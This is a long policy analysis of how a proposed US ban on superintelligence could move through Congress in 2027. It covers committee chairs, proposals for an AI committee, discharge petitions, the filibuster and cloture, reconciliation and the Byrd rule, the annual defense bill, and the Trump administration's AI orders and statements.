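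Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session to push through their own bill, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). That has not happened. Faisal reported in late November that there was still no consensus bill. Cruz has only a few weeks left as chair.

The failure is a bad sign for a ban. The negotiators included the majority leader and the chair of the responsible committee, and they wanted a power over releases that would have left companies free to develop any model. If they could not agree on that, a bill that restricts development itself will have trouble attracting any Republican with similar influence. However, Thune and Cruz were willing to discuss letting the government block a model, which would have been surprising a year earlier.

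### The chairs of the next Congress

Cantwell will matter more than any other chair if a ban goes to Commerce. In October she published a framework for AI legislation built around federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Hashim and Irwin write that it calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. The framework does not mention overriding state laws, and one industry-friendly commentator called that omission a non-starter for any compromise.

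Cantwell's record suggests that she wants to regulate the most advanced systems rather than forbid them. When she last chaired the committee, in 2024, it approved her bill to give a federal AI safety institute a permanent legal basis. She is also prepared to stop a popular bill. In 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but Cantwell thought its enforcement provisions were too weak and did not take it up in the Senate, and it died. A ban has strong enforcement provisions, so that objection would not apply. But as chair she would have an obvious reason to put her own testing plan ahead of a ban.

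Lofgren could be harder to persuade. She represents part of Silicon Valley, and in 2024 she opposed a California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models, partly because she thought it focused on hypothetical dangers. The break-ins of 2026 have made those dangers less hypothetical, and she has since demanded security information from the leading companies. Still, a ban on systems that do not exist yet would go much further than the bill she opposed.

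None of the likely chairs in the table has sponsored the ban. Pallone opposed the 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws, but that is better evidence of his view of state power than of his view of superintelligence. Hassan's record is more relevant because in December 2024 she joined two Republicans and two other members of the Democratic caucus in sponsoring a bill to create a federal office that would review frontier models before release for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Coons has concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China.

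Sanders will probably chair the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which covers employment, because he is its senior Democratic-caucus member. He could hold hearings on AI and jobs and ask witnesses about superintelligence, but the committee could not mark up his bill unless the Senate referred it there.

The Republicans on these committees also matter, because a chair who wants 60 votes on the floor will look for some of those votes in committee. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the outgoing chair of House Energy and Commerce, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue." A kill switch would stop a model after something goes wrong, and supporters of a ban would have to persuade Republicans like Guthrie to act beforehand.

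Schumer's office told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming chairs on an AI agenda for January. A ban that is not on that agenda will have to compete with it, and with investigations, for meeting time. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that Democrats would print enough subpoenas to use up whole forests, in a post quoted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers have already promised inquiries into AI companies, data centers, surveillance, Nvidia's chip sales and other subjects, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Some of those inquiries could help a ban by uncovering incidents that companies have not disclosed.

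### Proposals for an AI committee

Several Democrats think the existing committees are too slow or too divided to deal with AI and want to create a new one. Its value to supporters of a ban would depend mostly on whether it could approve bills. Most select committees can only hold hearings and write reports, and the standing committees decide what to do with their findings.

| Proposal | Chamber | Could it approve bills? |
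|---|---|---|
| Luján's select committee | Senate | Only if the Senate gave it that power |
| Lieu's select committee | House | Only if the House gave it that power |
| Van Hollen's joint committee | Both | Probably not, though it would help draft them |
| Slotkin's joint committee | Both | Yes, if it copied its model in full |

*Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate committee on 29 September, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy. A panel could do that without power over bills. Ruben Gallego of Arizona filed a resolution the same month for a similar committee that could subpoena executives, their communications and their companies' finances, according to Faisal. The Office of Senator Gallego listed many subjects for the committee to study and hold hearings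 on, including national security, jobs, children and energy. The committee's instructions also included finding safeguards that keep the United States in the lead in AI development, a goal that weighs against a ban.

Hickenlooper took up the idea of a select committee in his 19 November letter to the two candidates for Senate leader, writing that it could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, so at least one advocate of a new committee is open to a partial ban.

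Lieu privately pitched his select committee to House Democratic leaders before the election. It would be the easiest to create, because the House adopts its rules by majority vote when a new Congress opens, and Democrats could include the committee in those rules on 3 January. The House's recent select committees on climate change and on competition with China had no power to approve bills, and Lieu's probably wouldn't either unless the leadership decided otherwise.

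Van Hollen's joint committee of House and Senate members would work on bipartisan legislation, while the standing committees would keep their oversight role. None of today's joint committees can send a bill to the floor. He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress independent technical advice until it closed in 1995. This proposal could survive his defeat in the leadership race, since it would give committee chairs better advice without reducing their authority.

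Slotkin made the most ambitious proposal. In an interview published on 7 December, she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also proposed a bipartisan joint committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress established in 1946.

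The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was unusually powerful. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber in the same party. Bills mainly about atomic energy went to it, and its members could report the same text to both chambers. They usually also settled differences between the versions the House and Senate passed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," so committee members often knew things the rest of Congress did not.

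A joint committee on AI could solve the referral problem almost completely. It would handle a ban for both chambers, with staff who understood the subject and access to secret information about the models. Slotkin's proposed pause could give the committee time to write permanent rules, but Congress would have to enact the pause first, and that bill would face the same obstacles as any other.

The precedent is also a warning to supporters of a ban, because the Joint Committee became a champion of the technology it oversaw. Its leaders pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, and for decades the committee promoted civilian nuclear power. By the 1970s critics thought it was too close to the industry and the agency to judge safety fairly. Congress took away its power over bills in 1977 and divided its subjects among other committees. An AI committee full of members who hoped to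 attract data centers could also come to promote the technology, and supporters of a ban would then have no other committee to take their bill to.

Existing chairs have reasons to resist a new AI committee that would take jurisdiction from them. Members may wait decades to lead a committee, and jurisdiction over AI brings attention, donations and influence over a very large industry. Van Hollen pointed out that AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate, which is a good argument for coordination but also means that every chair would have something to lose. A committee that only studies AI threatens them less, so Congress is more likely to create that kind. Luján and Hickenlooper both sit on Commerce, the committee with the most to lose, which suggests that at least some of its members would accept a study-only committee.

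Trump could not block any of these committees, because each chamber controls its own rules, but Senate Republicans could filibuster a resolution to create one.

A study committee might not bring a ban much closer. In 2023 Schumer organized private forums on AI, outside the committee system, and in 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that left the standing committees to write the bills. No comprehensive AI law followed. A new committee with subpoena power would learn more than senators did from the forums, but members who did not want to vote on a ban could put off the vote until it reported.

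### Ways around a committee

House members can use a discharge petition to take a bill away from a committee. Any member can file one once the committee has had the bill for 30 legislative days (days on which the House meets). If 218 members sign it, they can force a vote after a further waiting period. A related version, directed at the Rules Committee, also lets supporters set the terms of debate.

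Discharge petitions usually fail. Members filed more than 560 between 1931 and 2002, but fewer than 50 got enough signatures, and only a handful of the bills became law. Signing one publicly defies the majority's leaders, who control committee seats and a good deal of campaign money. But leaders sometimes respond to the threat of a petition by scheduling a vote themselves, to avoid losing control of the floor.

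The 119th Congress used discharge petitions with unusual success. In November 2025, four Republicans joined the Democrats to complete a petition forcing a vote on releasing the government's files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The House then passed the bill by 427 to 1, and it became law a week after the petition was completed. Once a vote was certain, almost nobody wanted to be on record against the bill. A vote on a superintelligence ban is unlikely to put members under the same pressure, because they could give voters a respectable reason for opposing it, such as competition with China.

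A petition for a ban will be harder to complete in the new House. Republicans will have at most 176 seats, so even if all of them signed, at least 42 Democrats would have to defy their leadership. If Jeffries supported a ban, its supporters would not need a petition, because the Speaker can use the Rules Committee to bring up a bill that no other committee has approved.

Skipping a committee is much easier in the Senate. When a bill comes up for its second reading, a senator can object to further proceedings, and the bill then goes directly onto the calendar, the list of bills available for floor action. Leaders routinely do this with bills they want to bring up quickly. Sanders could do it with his ban in January without anyone's permission.

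A bill on the calendar does not automatically get a vote. By custom the majority leader decides what the Senate takes up, and opponents can filibuster even the motion to begin debate. Skipping Commerce would therefore let Sanders avoid Cantwell's objections but not Schumer's. Senators can try to pass a bill faster by asking for unanimous consent, but a single objection defeats the request. Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

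A bill that skips committee also reaches the floor without a hearing record, and members have had no chance to correct its text. That would give hesitant senators an easy reason to vote against a ban with disputed definitions and 20-year prison terms. Supporters would do better to get a hearing first, even from a skeptical chair, and to place a bill directly on the calendar only if Schumer has already agreed to bring it up.

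## Winning votes in the House and Senate

If Schumer did bring up a ban, 60 senators would still have to vote to end debate. The House has no such requirement, and a united majority there can pass almost anything. But Democrats disagree about a ban, and many of their new members come from districts that recently elected Republicans.

### How the House majority brings up a bill

Most major bills reach the House floor under a special rule, a resolution written by the Rules Committee that sets the time for debate and lists the amendments members may offer. By tradition the majority takes nine of the committee's 13 seats and the Speaker picks who fills them, so the committee rarely defies the Speaker. The full House votes on the rule first, usually along party lines, and then debates the bill.

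A special rule can help a divided party. Jeffries could allow a separate vote on removing the precursor clause, the part of the Sanders-Casar bill that probably covers models already in use. A moderate could vote to remove it and then vote for the rest of the bill. The committee could also rewrite the text, and the House would accept the changes by adopting the rule.

The House has a faster procedure, called suspension of the rules, for bills with little opposition. It limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and requires support from two-thirds of those voting. The AI Kill Switch Act might pass this way, but a ban would not.

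### What the new House majority can afford to lose

If all 435 members vote and every Republican opposes a ban, it can still pass with up to 41 Democrats against it, or 44 if Democrats win all three undecided seats. That is a large margin by recent standards, but more Democrats than that opposed an ambitious bill the last time the party had a majority of this size.

In June 2009 the House voted on a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, written by Henry Waxman and Ed Markey, now a senator. Forty-four Democrats voted no, and the bill passed by 219 to 212 only because eight Republicans supported it. The Senate never voted on it. The same number of defections from a caucus of 259 would leave 215 votes for a ban, three short of a majority.

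The climate bill is a fair comparison because it also imposed costs on a powerful industry to prevent a danger that many voters considered distant. Unlike a ban, though, it had President Obama's support, and some large companies had lobbied for a cap on emissions. Members from competitive districts also remember that many of those who took a political risk by voting for the bill lost their seats in 2010, after it had failed in the Senate, although the economy and health care probably contributed more to those losses.

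The most likely Democratic opponents are members from competitive districts and members close to business. Democrats won 215 seats in 2024 and will now have at least 259, so their majority depends on districts they did not hold two years ago. The New Democrat Coalition, the main group of business-friendly House Democrats, had more than 100 members in the outgoing Congress. If about two-fifths of a group that size voted with Republicans against a ban, they could defeat it.

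The economic argument against a ban will influence both groups. Claims Journal reported that technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. A ban that covered existing models would presumably cause a larger fall, and constituents with retirement savings would complain to their members of Congress.

Speakers seldom hold a vote they expect to lose, and they usually avoid bills that most of their own party opposes. Jeffries would therefore want at least 130 Democrats behind a ban and confidence that it would reach 218 votes. If he couldn't find the votes, the House would probably never vote on the bill. The Sanders-Casar text probably could not pass the House in 2027, but a ban limited to superintelligence itself, with the precursor clause removed, plausibly could.

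### The filibuster and cloture, step by step

*Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (Heitshusen and Beth, 2017) defines filibustering as any use of delaying or obstructive tactics to keep a measure from coming to a vote. Senators can filibuster because Senate rules put few limits on debate. They once had to hold the floor and keep talking, but today they only need to object.

The Senate's formal way to end debate is Rule XXII, the cloture rule, which Oleszek (2008), in *Cloture*, traces to 1917. For a ban, it would work like this:

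1. **Motion to proceed.** The majority leader moves to take up the bill. Opponents can filibuster this motion as well as the bill.
2. **Cloture motion.** Sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate.
3. **Cloture vote.** The Senate votes two session days later. Ending debate takes three-fifths of all sitting senators, which is 60 if no seat is vacant.
4. **Final hours.** After a successful vote, senators can use up to 30 more hours. They can then take up the bill by simple majority.
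5. **Second round.** The leader repeats steps 2 to 4 to end debate on the bill itself. At this stage amendments have to be germane to the bill.
6. **Passage.** A simple majority passes the bill.

The threshold in step 3 stays at 60 votes even when senators are absent, so a vote of 59 to 0 would fail. Opponents can skip the vote, but supporters have to get 60 senators to the chamber. If the House and Senate pass different texts, the final version may need another cloture vote.

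Overcoming a filibuster takes floor time as well as votes. Two rounds of cloture can easily take more than a week, a long time for a majority leader who also wants to pass health care bills and vote on nominees. Opponents may not even have to filibuster. *Minority Rights and Senate Procedures* (Schneider 2005) explains that the threat alone can keep the Senate from considering a bill.

Sanders could try to get a vote by offering his ban as an amendment to another bill. Schneider notes that senators can propose unrelated amendments to most bills. The majority leader can usually prevent this by filling all the available amendment slots first, and senators often agree to require 60 votes for a controversial amendment anyway. Even if the amendment failed, the vote would show which senators support a ban.

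### Counting to 60

Sanders is the only known Senate sponsor of a ban, so any vote count depends on assumptions about the other senators. A united Democratic caucus of 56 would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and each Democrat who opposed the ban would add one to that number.

| Case | Democratic caucus against | Democratic caucus in favor | Republicans needed | Share of the 44 Republicans |
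|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 6 | 50 | 10 | 23% |
| Middling | 18 | 38 | 22 | 50% |
| Poor | 36 | 20 | 40 | 91% |

The favorable case assumes a narrow bill, Schumer's support and probably another serious AI incident. The six opponents are the incoming Democrats from Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Mississippi, South Carolina and Texas, all states that Trump won by more than ten points in 2024. Counting them as opponents is a guess based on geography, and some could support the bill, since distrust of AI companies is common in those states too.

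In the middle case, about a third of the Democratic caucus votes no. That could happen if Schumer let senators vote as they liked, or if committee chairs such as Cantwell argued for a testing law instead. In the poor case, the Senate votes on the current Sanders-Casar text, including its prison terms and precursor clause. That version might get fewer than twenty Democratic votes.

Recent laws give some idea of how many Republicans a bipartisan bill can attract. Solender points to three that passed the 117th Congress after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Of the 50 Republicans in the Senate, 19 voted for the infrastructure law, 17 for the semiconductor law and 15 for the gun safety law. The same shares of the new Republican caucus would be 13 to 17 senators, which is more than ten but well short of 22.

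Even ten Republican senators would be much harder to find for a ban. The first two laws paid for projects in senators' own states, and the gun law was modest enough for its Republican backers to defend at home. None of the three required Republicans to oppose a President of their own party. Mitch McConnell, Susan Collins and Thom Tillis, who voted for all three, also leave the Senate in January. The Republicans who remain come mostly from safer states, where a primary challenger endorsed by Trump is a bigger threat than a Democrat.

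Hawley is the most plausible first Republican vote, and no one has publicly identified the other nine. Supporters may gain more by changing the bill than by lobbying for it as it stands. A revision that wins back five Democrats adds as many votes as persuading five Republicans, and some revisions might gain votes from both parties.

A crisis could also change the vote count. In a Reuters report, Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, said a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition to AI regulation. He was talking about regulation in general, not a ban on superintelligence. After a disaster, most senators would probably turn first to shutdown powers and compulsory testing, because bills for both already exist and have Republican sponsors.

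### Could a ban pass through reconciliation?

A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate because federal law limits debate on it to 20 hours. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The committees' proposals then become a single bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) describes reconciliation as an optional procedure, mainly for permanent spending and revenue programs.

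In the early years of reconciliation, committees used it to pass many other kinds of provisions, including some with no budget effect. The Senate adopted the Byrd Rule in 1985 and 1986 to stop this, according to Congressional Research Service (2008). A senator who thinks a provision is extraneous can raise a point of order. The presiding officer rules on it, relying on the parliamentarian's advice. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, as *Summary of the Byrd Rule* explains. A provision that breaks the rule therefore needs the 60 votes that its sponsors used reconciliation to avoid.

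The rule has six tests, and a provision that fails any one of them is extraneous. The table applies the tests to a criminal ban on superintelligence and to a heavy tax on large training runs.

| A provision is extraneous if it... | Criminal ban | Heavy training tax |
|---|---|---|
| Does not change spending or revenue | Yes, except perhaps for fines | No, unless it stops all training |
| Costs money when its committee has missed its budget target | Probably not | No, because it raises money |
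| Falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it | Depends on the committee | No, if the Finance Committee submits it |
| Has a budget effect that is "merely incidental" to its policy | Yes | Quite possibly |
| Increases deficits after the years the bill covers | Probably not | Probably not |
| Changes Social Security | No | No |

A criminal ban would clearly fail the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to their policy aim. Prison terms do not raise revenue, and any money from fines would be incidental to the prohibition. The parliamentarian applied the rule strictly in 2021, when Democrats tried to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour through reconciliation. The Congressional Budget Office expected the increase to add $54 billion to deficits over ten years, but the parliamentarian still advised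 that it broke the rule. Senator Bernie Sanders forced a vote on keeping the increase in the bill and lost by 58 to 42, with eight members of the Democratic caucus voting against him.

A tax looks more promising because reconciliation is meant for raising money, but the more training runs the tax prevented, the harder it would be to defend as a budget measure. Suppose developers plan 20 large training runs a year, at $500 million each. A 20% tax would raise $2 billion if they went ahead with all of them. A 1,000% tax would add $5 billion to the cost of each run. If that stopped all 20, the tax would raise nothing, and opponents could call it a ban in the form of a tax.

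Two precedents suggest what reconciliation might allow. In 2022 Democrats used it to charge oil and gas facilities for methane emissions above set levels, so a tax can be designed to change companies' behavior. In 2025 Republicans tried to remove gun silencers from a federal registration system. After the parliamentarian objected, they cut the $200 tax on silencers to zero but kept the registration requirement. Under these precedents, a moderate tax on training AI models would probably survive, while rules on who may train a model would not.

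A moderate tax would not stop superintelligence, because companies that expect enormous profits from it would pay the tax and continue. The largest companies would also gain an advantage over smaller rivals. The tax might slow companies down somewhat, and the revenue could pay for federal testers. Supporters of a ban would probably find reconciliation more useful for funding testers than for slowing companies down, since a reconciliation bill can give an agency money directly but not much new regulatory power.

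The President can also veto a reconciliation bill, like any other bill. The Congressional Research Service counted 19 that became law between 1980 and March 2008, and three that Presidents vetoed.

### Changing the Senate's rules by simple majority

A majority can weaken the filibuster without 60 votes through a maneuver called the nuclear option. A senator claims that ending debate on a bill takes only a simple majority, and the presiding officer rejects the claim under the existing rule. The majority then votes to overturn that ruling, which sets a new precedent. Democrats did this for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans extended it to Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

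Democrats would need 51 votes, because a tie would leave the ruling in place. They could lose five members of their caucus and still reach 51, so the six senators in the favorable case above would be enough to stop them.

Schumer has not committed either way since the election, according to *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026). In January 2022 he forced a vote on a narrower change, which would have required senators to keep talking if they wanted to block voting rights bills. The change won 48 votes and failed because two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, opposed it. Both have since left the Senate. That vote shows Schumer was willing to weaken the filibuster when a Democratic President was ready to sign the bill, but there will be no Democratic President in 2027.

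Van Hollen called the filibuster anti-democratic and favored a talking filibuster, in which opponents would have to hold the floor, but he said reform was "not a day one issue" (Inquisitr, *Van Hollen pushes filibuster reform with 6 public backers to Schumer's 16*, 2026). In a letter to colleagues, he proposed first looking for at least four Republican votes, then discussing how much obstruction would justify a change. He listed voting rights, political corruption and money in politics, but not AI, as subjects that might require one (Stevenson, *Van Hollen makes final pitch as Democrats vote on majority leader*, 2026).

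Van Hollen's 12 votes in the leadership election do not show how many Democrats would change the filibuster rule. One came from Adam Hamilton of Kansas, who supported him despite disagreeing with him on some issues (Rosenberg 2026, *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises 'Economic Populism'*). Some of Schumer's voters may also want reform. Markey said the filibuster had to be part of the conversation, while Andy Kim of New Jersey called a rules change "very much a double-edged sword" and wanted to try other routes first.

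A talking filibuster might delay a ban without stopping it. Senate rules generally allow each senator two speeches on the same question in one legislative day. A legislative day can last for weeks if the Senate recesses overnight instead of adjourning. If 44 opponents each gave two four-hour speeches, they could fill 352 hours, or about two weeks of debate around the clock. They could then each speak twice more on an amendment. Schumer would have to be willing to set aside all other Senate business to pass a ban.

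Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Steve Daines, a retiring Montana Republican, have proposed a smaller package of Senate rule changes. According to Mesa, it would keep the 60-vote threshold in general but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. It would also cut the time after cloture from 30 hours to 12. The sponsors want a vote before Daines leaves in January. They need 67 votes because the package would change the written rules rather than set a precedent.

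The package could matter more for AI legislation than abolishing the filibuster would, because several of the narrower AI bills already have sponsors from both parties. Whether a ban could benefit would depend on how many Republicans a bill needs to count as bipartisan, and a ban currently has none. The package also looks unlikely to win the support of 67 senators in the next few weeks.

A lower threshold would help a ban only if most Democrats already supported it. The Vice President, a Republican, could break a tie against the bill, so supporters would need 51 senators, including one Republican in the favorable case, 13 in the middling case and 31 in the poor one. Democrats also have little reason to use the nuclear option while Trump can veto the bills they pass, and Mesa expects no decisive fight over the filibuster before the 2028 election. Trump spent much of 2026 urging Republicans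 to abolish it to pass an elections bill, but Thune told him there weren't enough votes.

### Adding a ban to the annual defense bill

Mills also said in the Reuters report that Democrats could try to put AI rules into the routine bills that Congress has to pass every year. The main candidate is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. It still needs 60 votes in the Senate, but usually gets them from both parties. A senator who dislikes one provision has to weigh it against military pay, weapons programs and bases at home.

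AI provisions had mixed results in the defense bill that Congress finished in December 2025. The Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which Republican Jim Banks of Indiana and Democrat Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts had promoted. The act would have required chip companies to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final text.

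House Republican leaders wanted to use the same bill to override state AI laws, an idea the Senate had rejected in July 2025. They also gave up, after meeting opposition in both parties. One AI provision that did become law required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The provision required a study but placed no restrictions on anyone.

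Banks tried again in 2026 with a stricter measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. In July he got it into the Senate committee's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By September, Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip limits, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026).

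By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Politico, quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Neither chamber has yet voted on the final text.

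If the limits become law, they will show that Congress can use the defense bill to stop a powerful AI company from selling its best product to China, even after heavy lobbying. A superintelligence ban would still be much harder to pass. Export controls on China fit naturally in a defense bill, and Congress has regulated exports for decades. The industry was also divided, since Microsoft had publicly supported the 2025 version. A ban would restrict American companies at home, and the leading developers would have strong reason to oppose it together.

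### Why leaders can remove a contested provision

The chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services committees settle most of the final defense bill's text, often in private talks without a formal conference between the chambers. If a provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, they normally ask that committee's leaders to agree to it. The top leaders of both parties in each chamber also have a say.

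Negotiations over a ban could involve 26people. The five main parts of the Sanders-Casar bill fall under four Senate committees and five House committees. If negotiators consulted the chair and senior minority member of each, that would be 18 people, plus the four Armed Services leaders and the four party leaders. Not all 26 would have an absolute veto, but an objection from almost any of them could be enough to block a ban. Each party holds half of these positions, so the party that loses an election would still be part of the talks.

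Dropping a provision is easy because both chambers vote on the final text as a whole, usually in December and without amendments, so nobody has to cast a recorded vote against the provision itself. Its supporters can oppose the whole defense bill in protest, but few want to vote against military pay over a provision that is already gone. Leaders care most about finishing on time with votes from both parties, so a provision that threatens either goal is an obvious one to cut.

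Members use this process on many subjects. In November 2026, Democrats were pressing negotiators to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel from the defense bill (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). By September, senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). S. 5105, a bill on the same subject, would let AI companies agree to delay risky models and would be far less controversial than a ban.

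The new Congress will write two defense bills, probably finishing them in December 2027 and December 2028. Supporters of a ban could use the first to seek a provision modest enough to survive the negotiations, such as one barring the Defense Department from developing or buying a superintelligent system. The Armed Services committees could approve that largely on their own authority. The provision would put a definition of superintelligence into federal law and deprive developers of one large customer, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still build such a system for other customers.

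## The President's signature or a veto override

A ban attached to the defense bill would still need President Trump's signature. Trump wants the United States to be the first to build the most powerful AI systems. Unless he changes his mind, supporters will need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The administration set out its policy in the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). Its first sentence puts the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan has three pillars:

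- Innovation: agencies would repeal rules that slow AI down, encourage freely downloadable models and adopt AI themselves, including in the military.
- Infrastructure: the government would speed up permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants, and open federal land to data centers.
- International diplomacy and security: the government would help sell American AI to allies, tighten controls on chip exports to rivals, and test frontier models for national security risks.

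The White House argued in its plan that neither Washington nor the states should "smother" such an important technology with red tape so early in its development. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related grants, and to limit funding if those rules might make the grants less effective. But it promised not to interfere with states that pass "prudent laws." The plan did not define the term, which left the administration free to decide later which laws were prudent.

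In the plan, the White House took some risks seriously. It acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a military research program on understanding and controlling AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with developers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Agencies would also add AI failures to their plans for responding to computer emergencies.

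The White House concluded from the passage about poor understanding that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense, so the government should fund research that makes it more usable. Supporters of a ban could quote the same passage to argue for one. The plan does not discuss superintelligence or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system.

The White House was stricter about biology. It wanted federally funded research laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it called for enforcement rather than voluntary promises. The administration will evidently accept a binding safety rule when the danger is familiar and the rule doesn't apply to AI developers.

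### Orders on state laws and model testing

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, and states that had passed them would lose some of their federal broadband money. California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

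An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so Trump also told two advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The result was the National Policy Framework of 20 March 2026, a four-page list of requests. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*). The framework also covers child safety, free speech and job training, and warns against vague standards and open-ended liability (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence would be a good example of a vague standard.

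On 2 June, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up classified tests of how well frontier models can hack computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

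The order also bars reading its testing section as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing." Congress could still create a licensing system, but the clause shows how far the administration was from accepting one, let alone a ban.

McQue (2026) called the administration's policy hands-off in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*. That term fits the administration's view of legislation better than its conduct, since by July officials had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. PYMNTS (2026) reported in *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* that a proposed system for vetting models had left some in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation.

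Trump seems willing to stop a particular model when the decision is his. A statutory ban would take that decision away from him and bind later Presidents too.

### What Trump said about superintelligence

On 14 September 2026, after AI company employees publicly warned of disaster, Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX." He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). In a post cited by Solender, he also promised that AI would "not be stopped" by "Destructive Forces" during his term. These statements leave little doubt that he opposes a ban, though they are not a formal veto threat, which the White House usually issues only when a bill nears a floor vote.

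Eight days later Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins," the remark that opponents of a ban now quote most readily. Roll Call reported that he had just announced he would call all AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that he began the sentence with "whoever wins AI" before switching terms. He was probably talking about AI in general, and the remark does not show that he had considered systems beyond human control.

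On 29 September, Trump issued an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," defined as whatever existing law calls AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to draft a new definition for Congress.

Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" would not change the Sanders-Casar bill, which defines its own terms. But if Congress adopted his usage, a "superintelligence ban" would sound like a ban on all AI, including chatbots and medical software. Supporters might then need another name for what they want to prohibit. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes a Politico report that describes the order as an attempt to rebrand AI amid calls to restrain it.

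### Signs of softening and dissent among his allies

On the day of the renaming, Trump also signed an accord on AI safety with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business. The accord provides for internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He praised it as "morally binding," which means nobody can enforce it in court.

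On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December the companies are supposed to set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Independent committees of their boards aim to meet by 31 January to review progress, according to a White House statement reported by the Thai news agency InfoQuest.

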